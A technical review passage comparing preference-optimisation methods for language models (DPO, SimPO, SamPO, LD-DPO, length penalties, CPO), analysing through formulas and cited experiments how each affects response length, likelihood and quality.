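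It is unclear why the extra training produced longer answers. Training pushes down the probability of the end-of-sequence tokens in rejected responses, which may have left the model unable to stop. Or the model may have moved so far from ordinary text that the length of its answers no longer reflected the preferences in the data. Measuring length at every checkpoint would show whether the answers shrank before they grew. If they did, a developer who looked only at the final model would draw the wrong conclusion about what the preference pairs had taught it.

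Yamamoto and Kawahara describe a lower learning rate, an earlier stop and a smaller dataset as interchangeable ways of reducing the training budget, reasoning that at a constant rate the total update is proportional to the rate times the number of steps. Their results suggest that this is only roughly true. Ordinary DPO scored 52.77% after a quarter of the epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 56.27% after the full epoch at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, although that product is the same for both. Reruns of the same setting differed by only about one point. Smaller steps seem to have done less harm than the same total in larger steps, so stopping early doesn't fully make up for a learning rate that is too high.

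IPO did worse in this experiment than the 2024 results suggest. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, its accuracy fell from 55.68% at its best checkpoint to 45.98% at the end, while ordinary DPO lost only 1.4 points. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a version of IPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, which may explain the difference. With β = 0.1, its target is a margin of 5, which is modest for a sum over a whole response but very large for an average per token. Training would probably never reach that target, so it would provide little restraint.

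Standard benchmarks showed little of the damage. The DPO model that finished at 47.01% had lost only about 1.5 points on average across six tests of general ability, even though its answers were often unreadable.

Careful choice of settings prevented most of the harm from DPO but did not make it useful on this data. Yamamoto and Kawahara tried nine combinations of learning rate and data filter with ordinary DPO. The best checkpoint from any of them had an accuracy only 0.58 points above the original model's, well within the variation between runs. Most of the rejected answers were correct, a problem with the data that changing the learning rate cannot fix.

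### Further epochs

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tested the effect of training on the same pairs for four epochs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with β = 0.01 and a learning rate that started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and declined. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

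They compared DPO with their own method, SquaredPO, and with χPO, an earlier method that adds a second penalty alongside the KL divergence. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to the original model's.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

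One epoch of DPO barely improved the summaries, and further epochs made them much worse. The probability of the chosen responses also kept falling. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO.

Such persistent falls are not universal. When Pipano and colleagues trained a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57% for DPO and 1.64% for SquaredPO. With DPO, 93.72% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch fell again in the second, but only 39.99% continued to fall through the third. These percentages measure how often a probability fell, not by how much, and some falls are harmless. In the summary experiment, though, quality fell along with the probabilities.

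SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence in DPO's original objective with a different measure of distance. In effect, each response gets its own β:

β(y) = β · π_ref(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)

If a response becomes 20 times less probable than under the reference model, its β becomes 20 times as large. If the chosen response's probability then falls further, the loss rises much more steeply than in DPO.

The formula also reduces a pair's gradient weight much sooner. If the chosen response's probability stays the same and β is 0.01, the weight drops to 0.12 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 3.9. Ordinary DPO requires a fall of 200 with the same β, or 4 with β = 0.5. Pipano and colleagues ran all three methods at β = 0.01, so ordinary DPO with a larger β might provide some of SquaredPO's stability. SquaredPO's win rate stayed close to 50%, so its summaries were about as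 good as the original model's. The experiment shows a way to avoid damage over several epochs, but not that the extra epochs were worth running.

### Repeated rounds with new pairs

Some developers run DPO in rounds, each time sampling new responses from the latest model, building new pairs and training again. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied whether this strengthens a model's existing tendencies. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

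One experiment used 100 pairs to give a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round, the chosen responses came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. The rounds used 40 to 160 pairs and β values from 0.025 to 0.4. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait and how coherent they were.

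When each round continued from the last checkpoint, the optimism and the mystical tone grew over successive rounds, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give risky financial advice hardly grew. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow, except with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the increase stopped after the second round.

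The formula for the optimal model shows why continuing can have this effect. If every round uses the previous result as its reference and the reward stays the same, then after k rounds

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β)

When each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, k rounds at the same β have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. In the example with three styles, ten rounds at β = 1 end with the same 83%, 17% and 0% as one round at β = 0.1. Each round's model may stay close to the previous one while the distance from the original model keeps growing.

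When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model, they also used it as the reference, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the starting weights or the reference mattered more. A run that continued from the latest checkpoint but kept the original model as its reference would help to separate the two. They also assumed that the newest model's responses were always preferred. If people judged the responses afresh in each round, they might start to reject an extreme style.

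In a representative run, the average number of characters per sentence had fallen sharply by the fourth round, even though the mystical answers were typically long. One answer to a lonely or anxious user includes the lines "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." These results are evidence that DPO can shorten sentences without producing short responses. But clipped sentences may have been part of the style the researchers planted, in which case DPO amplified them along with the rest of that style.

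Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. It rose as the optimistic trait grew, so the model became less predictable from token to token while its answers became more alike in attitude. In three runs the branching factor later dropped sharply, and the answers lost much of their coherence. Those runs had the lowest values of β and the larger datasets: β = 0.025 with 120 or 160 pairs, and β = 0.05 with 160 pairs.

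The experiment did not use brevity as a trait, but the same arithmetic would apply if a judge consistently preferred shorter answers. Several rounds could then produce a length collapse that no single round would. Developers who run DPO in rounds should therefore compare each new model with both the original and the previous model.

### An order for tuning

The learning rate is the best setting to tune first, because a rate that is too high can damage the model before the first checkpoint. For full training of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one could start with 5 × 10⁻⁷ and also try half and twice that rate, keeping β at 0.1 and training for one epoch each time. The right rate depends on the setup. Roe and colleagues used a peak rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA and batches of two pairs, while Pipano and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ with LoRA and batches of 64.

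Each run should save checkpoints early, for example after 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the epoch. At every checkpoint, the model should answer the same held-out prompts to measure median length, the share of answers at the length cap, variety and quality. The loss and the accuracy on pairs are useful for spotting bugs but not for choosing between checkpoints. If quality peaks at the earliest checkpoint, a lower learning rate is worth trying before settling for an early stop, because smaller steps did less harm for the same total.

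β comes next. The average gradient weight at the chosen checkpoint shows what a change is likely to do. If it is still near 0.5, few pairs have faded. Lowering β will then make little difference, while raising it will make pairs fade sooner. If the average weight has fallen to 0.1, most pairs are contributing little, and a lower β would keep them active for longer. Runs with different values of β may peak at different times, so the fair comparison is between their best checkpoints, with the KL divergence reported alongside quality. When answers have moved too far in length or style, a higher β is the natural change to try, although the evidence on length suggests that it may not be enough by itself.

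The number of epochs can be chosen last. A second epoch is worth trying only if the final checkpoint of the first is the best so far and its answers have kept a suitable length and variety. Many learning-rate schedules lower the rate to nearly zero by the end of the planned run. With such a schedule, a two-epoch run has a higher rate than a one-epoch run for most of the first epoch, so its halfway checkpoint differs from the shorter run's final checkpoint.

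## SimPO and other corrections for length

Careful settings limit how far DPO moves a model. Several methods instead change DPO's loss so that the length of a response counts for less. Their inventors mostly wanted to stop responses from getting longer, and there is much less evidence on whether these methods also stop responses from getting shorter.

### How length enters the margin

In DPO's margin Δ, which leaves out β, each summed log-ratio is a number of tokens times a mean log-ratio per token. Let T_c and T_r be the two lengths and m_c and m_r the two means. Then

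Δ = T_c · m_c − T_r · m_r = T̄ · (m_c − m_r) + m̄ · (T_c − T_r)

where T̄ is the average of the two lengths and m̄ the average of the two means. The per-token part, T̄ · (m_c − m_r), grows when the chosen response's tokens gain more probability than the rejected one's. The length part, m̄ · (T_c − T_r), depends only on how the tokens of both responses have moved together and on which response is longer.

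The length part can lower the loss without the model learning to distinguish the responses. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training has made every token in both about 5% less probable, a mean log-ratio of −0.05. The sums are −5 and −10, so Δ is 5. With β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.474, although the mean change per token is the same for both responses. If the chosen response were the longer one, the same fall in probability would raise the loss, and a similar rise in every token's probability would lower it.

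A general rise in token probabilities soon reaches a limit because no probability can exceed 1, but log-probabilities can fall indefinitely. When rejected responses are long, DPO can therefore easily keep lowering its loss by reducing token probabilities in general, and some of the lost probability may go to the end-of-sequence token.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. By the formula above, this is true only when tokens gain probability on average. When both responses lose probability, as often happens in DPO, the bias reverses.

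### SimPO's loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its mean log-probability under the model in training:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β · ℓ(y_c) − β · ℓ(y_r) − γ)

SimPO has no reference model, so β only scales the difference between the means and no longer sets the penalty for moving away from a reference. The target margin, γ, is a positive number that sets how large a lead the chosen response should have.

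For example, a chosen response might have 200 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected response 20 tokens with a mean of −1.0.

1. The summed log-probabilities are −160 and −20. A comparison of sums puts the rejected response far ahead, simply because it has fewer tokens.
2. The means put the chosen response ahead by 0.2.
3. With β = 2, that lead becomes 0.4. Subtracting γ = 1 leaves −0.6, so the loss is −log σ(−0.6) = 1.04.
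4. The gradient weight is σ(0.6) = 0.65. With γ = 0 it would be 0.40.

The target margin thus keeps the weight high on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. In this example, the weight falls to one half only when the chosen response's lead in mean log-probability reaches γ/β, or 0.5, which makes its tokens about 1.65 times as probable, on geometric average, as the rejected response's. Training continues to widen the lead beyond that point, with a gradually shrinking weight, so γ does not cap the lead.

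Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but their four main runs used γ/β from 0.12 to 0.8. As they raised γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the mean log-probability of the chosen responses. They say this decline can eventually make the model degenerate.

### Why SimPO averages log-probabilities

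Meng and colleagues designed SimPO not to prevent short answers but to avoid the memory and compute that a reference model requires, and to train on a quantity closer to what matters when a model generates text. DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but the response can still be improbable. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower mean log-probability than the rejected one.

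How much this mismatch matters is debatable. Beam search, which builds several candidate responses, often ranks them by mean log-probability, but ordinary sampling picks one token at a time without computing that mean. Meng and colleagues used sampling or took the most probable token at each step, so their results don't depend on ranking responses by the mean during generation.

SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. According to the SimPO paper, DPO could match SimPO's memory use by computing the reference model's probabilities in a separate pass.

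SimPO has to average log-probabilities over tokens because it has no reference model. If the worked pair used summed log-probabilities instead, with β = 0.1 and no γ, the scaled margin would start at −14 and the gradient weight would be almost 1. If the short response were the chosen one, the scaled margin would be +14 and the weight about one in a million. Training would therefore act almost entirely on pairs whose chosen response is longer, and would raise the probability of long text.

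Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division by length. They used two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The Base version had only gone through SFT on a public dataset, and the Instruct version was an existing chat model. A GPT-4 judge compared the answers with a stronger model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general prompts, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical ones. The table gives the plain win rate for Arena-Hard and, for AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Answer lengths are comparable only within a benchmark.

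| Model and benchmark | Length, SimPO | Length, without averaging | Win rate, SimPO | Win rate, without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 2,193 | 2,067 | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 539 | 679 | 21.0% | 16.3% |

Without averaging, answers were 22% to 26% longer in three cases and 6% shorter in the fourth, and quality fell in all four. The model trained on summed log-probabilities tended to write long, repetitive text. When the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, the model also gave it a lower mean log-probability, as expected if those pairs had little effect on training.

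The ablation shows that averaging keeps a reference-free loss from lengthening answers, but SimPO can still change their length. On AlpacaEval 2, the average length of the Base model's answers rose from 914 before preference training to 1,868 after SimPO and 1,477 after DPO. Across the four main settings, which also included two Llama 3 models, SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three and 3% shorter in one.

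Meng and colleagues nevertheless claim that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate was consistently higher than its raw one. In their own results, however, the raw rate was higher for the Mistral Instruct model, at 34.8% against 32.1%.

### Training without a reference model

Comparing DPO with a reference-free loss shows what the reference model contributes. One can rewrite DPO's loss as

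L = −log σ(β · log π_θ(y_c | x) − β · log π_θ(y_r | x) − γ_ref)

where γ_ref = β · log π_ref(y_c | x) − β · log π_ref(y_r | x)

DPO therefore has a separate target margin for every pair, set by the reference model. In the worked pair, if the reference model assigns the same probabilities as the model in training, then γ_ref is 0.1 · (−140) = −14. This cancels the −14 that made the summed, reference-free loss lopsided. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whatever the lengths of its responses. Length can affect the weight only as training changes the model's probabilities, through the length part of Δ.

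SimPO uses the same γ for every pair, so a pair's weight at the start of training depends on how probable its two responses already are under the SFT model. A pair whose chosen response has unusual wording gets more weight than one whose chosen response has routine wording.

SimPO also has no explicit restraint on how far the model moves. If the means in the worked pair fell from −0.8 and −1.0 to −2.8 and −3.5, the loss would improve from 1.04 to 0.51, even though the chosen response's tokens would become about a seventh as probable. The experiments on likelihood displacement showed that DPO permits a similar fall, so restoring the reference model would not by itself prevent it. But DPO measures each response against its starting probability, and its derivation includes a penalty for drift.

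Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO suitably, and they describe the KL divergence from the starting model as reasonably small. They credit low learning rates, varied preference data and the resilience of language models, but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

The learning rate mattered a good deal for a SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After users complained that the released model had lost ability in some areas, Meng and colleagues retrained it at several rates.

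| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Choosing the learning rate by the chat benchmark alone would have meant picking the highest one, which lowered the mathematics score by 21 points. By contrast, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model kept almost the same scores at rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the reference model is therefore not always harmful, but it makes tests outside the preference data more important.

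### Length-normalised DPO

It is possible to average over tokens and keep the reference model. Length-normalised DPO uses the loss

L = −log σ(β · (m_c − m_r))

with the mean log-ratios m_c and m_r defined earlier. The length part of the margin is gone, and the per-token part remains without its factor T̄. Lu and colleagues tested a version that multiplies by T̄ again, which gives exactly the per-token part of DPO's margin. It wrote 283 tokens on average where DPO wrote 372 and the SFT model 262, so it removed most of the lengthening.

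In a later appendix, Meng and colleagues report that adding averaging to DPO did not help consistently. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for the Mistral Base model but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for the Instruct model. Adding a target margin to DPO made almost no difference to the Base model (15.2%) and lowered the Instruct model's rate to 23.0%.

Their explanation is that the Base model's preference pairs had a strong length bias, while the Instruct model's pairs, which it had generated, were similar in length. This fits the formula for Δ, whose length part vanishes when T_c equals T_r, leaving little for averaging to remove. It doesn't explain why averaging made results worse. The best β or learning rate may have changed.

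The value of β has to change because averaging divides the gradient on each token by the length of the response. With β = 5, each token in a 250-token response gets a coefficient of 5/250 = 0.02, compared with 0.1 in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. The normalised loss with β = 5 therefore gives each token a smaller coefficient than ordinary DPO for any response longer than 50 tokens.

A pair's weight also falls later than in ordinary DPO. It drops to 0.12 when β times the margin reaches 2, which requires a difference of 0.4 between the mean log-ratios. In ordinary DPO with two 250-token responses, a difference of 0.08 is enough. If someone turns on normalisation in a training library but leaves β at 0.1, the difference would have to reach 20, so every pair would keep almost its full weight throughout the run.

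In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a one-billion-parameter mathematics model of the same name. They averaged the log-ratios over tokens so that the training signal would favour neither shorter nor longer solutions. They trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 5, which amounts to 0.001 per token on a 5,000-token solution. The chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

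Their results suggest that the solutions got longer anyway. They tested the model on seven mathematics benchmarks, with limits of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | 64,000 tokens: before DPO, after | 128,000 tokens: before DPO, after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.1%, 80.5% | 79.6%, 87.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 81.7%, 83.5% | 81.8%, 91.3% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 70.4%, 76.2% | 72.4%, 81.8% |
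| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7%, 62.4% | 66.5%, 74.2% |
| APEX Shortlist | 23.3%, 21.8% | 25.3%, 34.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2%, 52.3% | 59.4%, 66.0% |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1%, 15.4% | 20.5%, 24.7% |

Doubling the 64,000-token limit raised scores by at most 2.5 points before DPO and by 5.6 to 13.8 points after it. The most likely reason is that many solutions no longer fit within the original limit after DPO, although the two sets of runs also differed in how many requests the system handled at once. Averaging over tokens stops length from directly affecting the margin, but a model can still learn to write longer responses if the chosen solutions tend to contain longer reasoning than the rejected ones.

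### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues keep DPO's summed log-ratios and add a correction for length. They start from the RLHF objective and subtract α for every token of a response, which gives

average of (r(x, y) − α|y|) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The derivation then proceeds as for DPO, with r − α|y| in place of r. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x) + α|y|

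and the loss becomes

L = −log σ(βΔ + α · (|y_c| − |y_r|))

The length term has a plus sign, although a penalty might seem to need a minus, because it represents the part of the preference that length already explains. When the chosen response is longer, the term is positive and leaves less for the model to learn. With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of σ(−0.4) = 0.40 instead of 0.50 if its chosen response is 40 tokens longer, and 0.60 if it is 40 tokens shorter. A positive α therefore shifts training towards pairs whose chosen response is shorter, and reversing the sign in the loss would have the opposite effect.

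In the experiments, a positive α brought lengths close to the SFT model's, though answers were still slightly longer. The penalised models had slightly higher win rates than ordinary DPO on the dialogues and slightly lower ones on the Reddit summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. But penalised models with a small β, which wrote about as much as unpenalised models with β = 0.5, had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. So the penalty controlled length with less loss of quality than a larger β.

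The effect lasted through a longer run. After two epochs on the dialogues with α = 0.1, the penalised model wrote answers just over half as long as the ordinary DPO model's and had a higher win rate. Its KL divergence from the reference model was less than 40% of the ordinary DPO model's. However, the implicit reward still rose with length on answers the penalised models wrote, so the penalty offset the length bias without removing it.

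The penalty adds another setting to tune. Park and colleagues used values of α from 0.005 to 0.1 on the dialogues and from 0.05 to 0.5 on the summaries. In theory, even small values can shorten responses considerably, because the optimal model multiplies a response's probability by e^(−α/β) for each token. Suppose the reward does not depend on length and the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping at each position, so that its responses average 100 tokens. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the optimal model's responses would average fewer than 10 tokens. Real runs stop far short of this optimum, and people's preference for longer answers counteracts the penalty, but on data without that preference the penalty could cause length collapse.

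### Counting fewer tokens of the longer response

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, takes equal numbers of tokens from both responses. If the shorter response has T_m tokens, the method picks T_m tokens at random from the longer one and ignores the rest. It then computes DPO's loss as usual:

Δ = (sum of T_m log-ratios from y_c) − (sum of T_m log-ratios from y_r)

On average this equals T_m · (m_c − m_r), so SamPO also removes the length part of the margin and scales the per-token part by the shorter length. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because averaging smooths out differences between tokens, and SamPO did better than their averaged version in their tests. Its drawbacks are some randomness, a little extra computation and the loss of information from the ignored tokens. For responses of 20 and 200 tokens, each step uses only a tenth of the longer one.

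LD-DPO splits the longer response instead of sampling from it. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, count tokens fully up to the length of the shorter response and give the excess a weight a between 0 and 1 (their own symbol is α). The modified log-probability of a response is

(sum of log-probabilities of tokens 1 to T_m) + a · (sum of log-probabilities of the remaining tokens)

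LD-DPO with a = 1 is ordinary DPO, and with a = 0 the text beyond T_m has no influence. For responses of 100 and 300 tokens, ordinary DPO counts all 300 tokens of the longer one, while LD-DPO with a = 0.5 counts the last 200 at half weight, for the equivalent of 200 tokens in total. The weight a is another setting to choose, and if it is too low the model loses genuine preferences about how long responses end.

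In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters gave answers 10% to 40% shorter than they did with DPO. Weaker models were more sensitive to length, which agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues observed in their smallest Pythia model.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing than their results. They conclude that DPO pushes hardest on whichever response is less probable, usually the longer one. They rely on the same calculation as Yan and colleagues and overstate the imbalance for the same reason. They also argue that pushing down a long rejected response need not make a shorter one more likely. That may be true for a single pair, but pairs with shorter chosen responses can shorten answers severely, as they did in Qian's essay model.

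Lu and colleagues compared several corrections in the same setting. They trained two chat models on UltraFeedback and measured the length of their answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts. They also trained Pythia on the two datasets that Park and colleagues used. The figures are average token counts.

| Training | Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Pythia-2.8B, dialogues | Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries |
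|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 421 | – | – |
| DPO | 372 | 422 | 250 | 54 |
| DPO with Park's penalty | 250 | 377 | 246 | 47 |
| SamPO | 339 | 375 | 113 | 70 |
| SimPO | 336 | 375 | 15 | 32 |

No correction had the same effect in every test. SamPO more than halved DPO's length on the dialogues but lengthened the summaries. The length penalty removed all the extra length from Tulu2's answers but barely changed the dialogues, contrary to Park and colleagues' own result. The dialogue result may be unreliable, because Lu and colleagues give the same average, 246.28 tokens, for an unrelated method. Over three epochs on UltraFeedback, SamPO's answers hardly changed in length, while DPO's kept growing.

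### When the chosen response is the shorter one

All the corrections that keep the reference model reduce to ordinary DPO when the two responses have the same length. Averaging then only rescales β, SamPO counts every token, LD-DPO has no excess tokens to discount, and Park's added term is zero. These corrections could have done little for Qian's run on length-matched essays, because they don't remove a preference for a style that happens to be brief.

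When the chosen response is clearly shorter than the rejected one, the length corrections' effect on the end-of-sequence token becomes important. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes on a token's log-probability, before multiplying by the pair's gradient weight. The chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 200, including the end-of-sequence token in each. The SamPO figures are averages over its random choice of tokens.

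| Loss | Push for the chosen ending | Push against the rejected ending | Total push against rejected tokens 21 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18 |
| LD-DPO, β = 0.1, a = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 4.5 |
| SamPO, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| SimPO, β = 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

DPO pushes the model to stop where the chosen response stops and, equally strongly, not to stop where the rejected one stops. Averaging and SamPO make the push to stop ten times as strong as the push not to stop, and LD-DPO makes it twice as strong. But these methods also weaken the push against the long tail of the rejected response. That push may raise the end-of-sequence token's probability indirectly through squeezing, so a correction for length can reduce one pressure towards short answers while giving another relatively more influence. We can't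 tell from the arithmetic which pressure matters more.

Park's penalty has a more predictable effect. With α = 0.01, the added term for this pair is 0.01 · (20 − 200) = −1.8, which raises the pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.86. A positive α therefore gives more weight to the pairs that train the model to write short responses.

The best evidence that a correction can help comes from Lu and colleagues, who took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one and one where it was always shorter. Before preference training, Tulu2-13B averaged 49.7% over five benchmarks and scored 37.2% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions. DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses reduced these scores to 40.6% and 6.0%, while SamPO on the same pairs gave 49.7% and 33.9%. On the pairs with longer chosen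 responses, DPO and SamPO both averaged about 51%.

SamPO prevented most of the damage but didn't improve the average. These scores don't show whether the damaged model wrote very short answers or broken ones, so the experiment doesn't directly test for length collapse.

The imbalance between endings may have contributed to SamPO's two-word answers in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment. Their chosen responses all ended with the same template. Whenever the chosen response was shorter, SamPO counted that ending but usually left out the ending of the rejected response. But the chosen responses averaged more than 60 words, so the imbalance doesn't explain why the model skipped the reasoning before the template.

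On the Anthropic dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, although the chosen responses in that dataset average about 80 and are slightly longer than the rejected ones. In one case the chosen response was a promise to provide some links, and SimPO's whole answer was "Sure!" SimPO's summaries left out the subjects of sentences and were sometimes ungrammatical.

GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's dialogue answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so the problem was not visible from the win rate alone. On the summaries, the win rate was only 33%. The average length difference in the preference pairs cannot explain why SimPO shortened these answers. Averaging could be the cause, because it gives each token of a 10-token reply 20 times the influence of a token in a 200-token reply. The lack of a reference model to keep lengths near their starting point could also be the cause, but neither explanation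 has been tested directly. SimPO made Tulu2's answers longer, so its effect on length varies, and it does not always prevent length collapse.

Of these corrections, only Park's penalty lets a developer choose whether to favour shorter or longer responses. A negative α turns the penalty into a bonus for length and gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is longer. Park and colleagues did not test this, and the bonus would need to be very small. In the earlier example, where the reference model averages 100 tokens and β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.0005 per token would double the average length at the optimum. At a little over 0.001, the average would no longer be finite, because the bonus for each extra token outweighs the reference model's chance of stopping, and the optimal model would write until it reached the length limit.

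## CPO and DPO with a supervised term

DPO and the length corrections score the chosen response only relative to the rejected one, so their losses can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable. Adding a supervised term, the SFT loss on the chosen response, directly rewards the model for keeping that response probable. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) adds this term to a preference loss that uses no reference model, while other methods add it to ordinary DPO.

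### From DPO to CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, designed CPO for machine translation. SFT trains a model to copy human reference translations, but they found that strong models often produce better translations than the references. SFT also doesn't show the model flawed translations to avoid. DPO does show them, but it normally runs two models, which doubles the memory and the forward computation.

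To remove the second model, CPO assumes a reference that gives every response the same probability. That probability then appears in both log-ratios and cancels, leaving

L_pref = −log σ(β · log π_θ(y_c | x) − β · log π_θ(y_r | x))

CPO's reference has to be uniform over whole responses rather than over individual tokens. A reference that gave every token the same probability would make long responses far less probable than short ones, so the reference terms would cancel only for responses of equal length.

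Xu and colleagues justify the step with a bound. Suppose the reference is an ideal model that gives the chosen response probability 1 and the rejected response probability q. Let p_c and p_r be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training.

1. The DPO loss is log(1 + (p_r / (q · p_c))^β).
2. Adding the constant β · log q turns it into log(q^β + (p_r / p_c)^β).
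3. Because q is at most 1, this is no greater than log(1 + (p_r / p_c)^β), which is L_pref.

Lowering L_pref therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. But a model that gives the chosen response a probability of 1 must give the rejected one 0, which makes the constant infinite. In the limit, the expression in step 2 becomes β · log(p_r / p_c). This can decrease without limit, while L_pref levels off at zero, so the bound gives little information about the DPO loss once the chosen response is much more probable than the rejected one. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on synthetic data for search systems, also presents CPO as an approximation to DPO, but the experiments support the method better than the bound does.

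The supervised term comes from a constraint that the model should stay close to the distribution of chosen responses, measured by KL divergence. With the same ideal model, that divergence is just −log π_θ(y_c | x). Xu and colleagues add it with a weight of 1:

L_CPO = L_pref − log π_θ(y_c | x)

CPO is mostly SFT when measured by how much each part of the loss weights a token's gradient. The CPO paper uses β = 0.1, so the preference part weights each token's gradient by at most 0.1, while the supervised part weights the gradient of each token in the chosen response by 1.

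### The translation experiments

The training data covered translation between English and five other languages, in both directions. Each source sentence had three translations, one by a person, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues then trained. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated all three without a reference translation. The highest-rated translation became the chosen response and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. Together with some human-labelled pairs, this gave about 22,000 examples. Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on them for one epoch with LoRA.

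| Training | From English: KIWI-XXL, XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 82.66, 92.76 | 81.50, 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42, 92.54 | 81.99, 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07, 92.25 | 81.36, 86.58 |
| DPO + supervised term | 84.74, 93.53 | 82.42, 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74, 94.05 | 82.43, 89.11 |

SFT alone did not help much, and DPO alone made the translations slightly worse. Adding the supervised term to DPO produced most of CPO's advantage, so removing the reference model mainly saved resources. In a separate ablation, dropping either part of CPO's loss lowered quality. The preference part matters despite its small coefficient, since the supervised part alone is just SFT, which did not help much.

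The quality of the rejected translations mattered too. When Xu and colleagues created rejected translations by deleting and swapping words in the chosen ones, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. This fits the squeezing account, in which lowering the probability of already improbable text helps little, though the model may also have less to learn from scrambled text.

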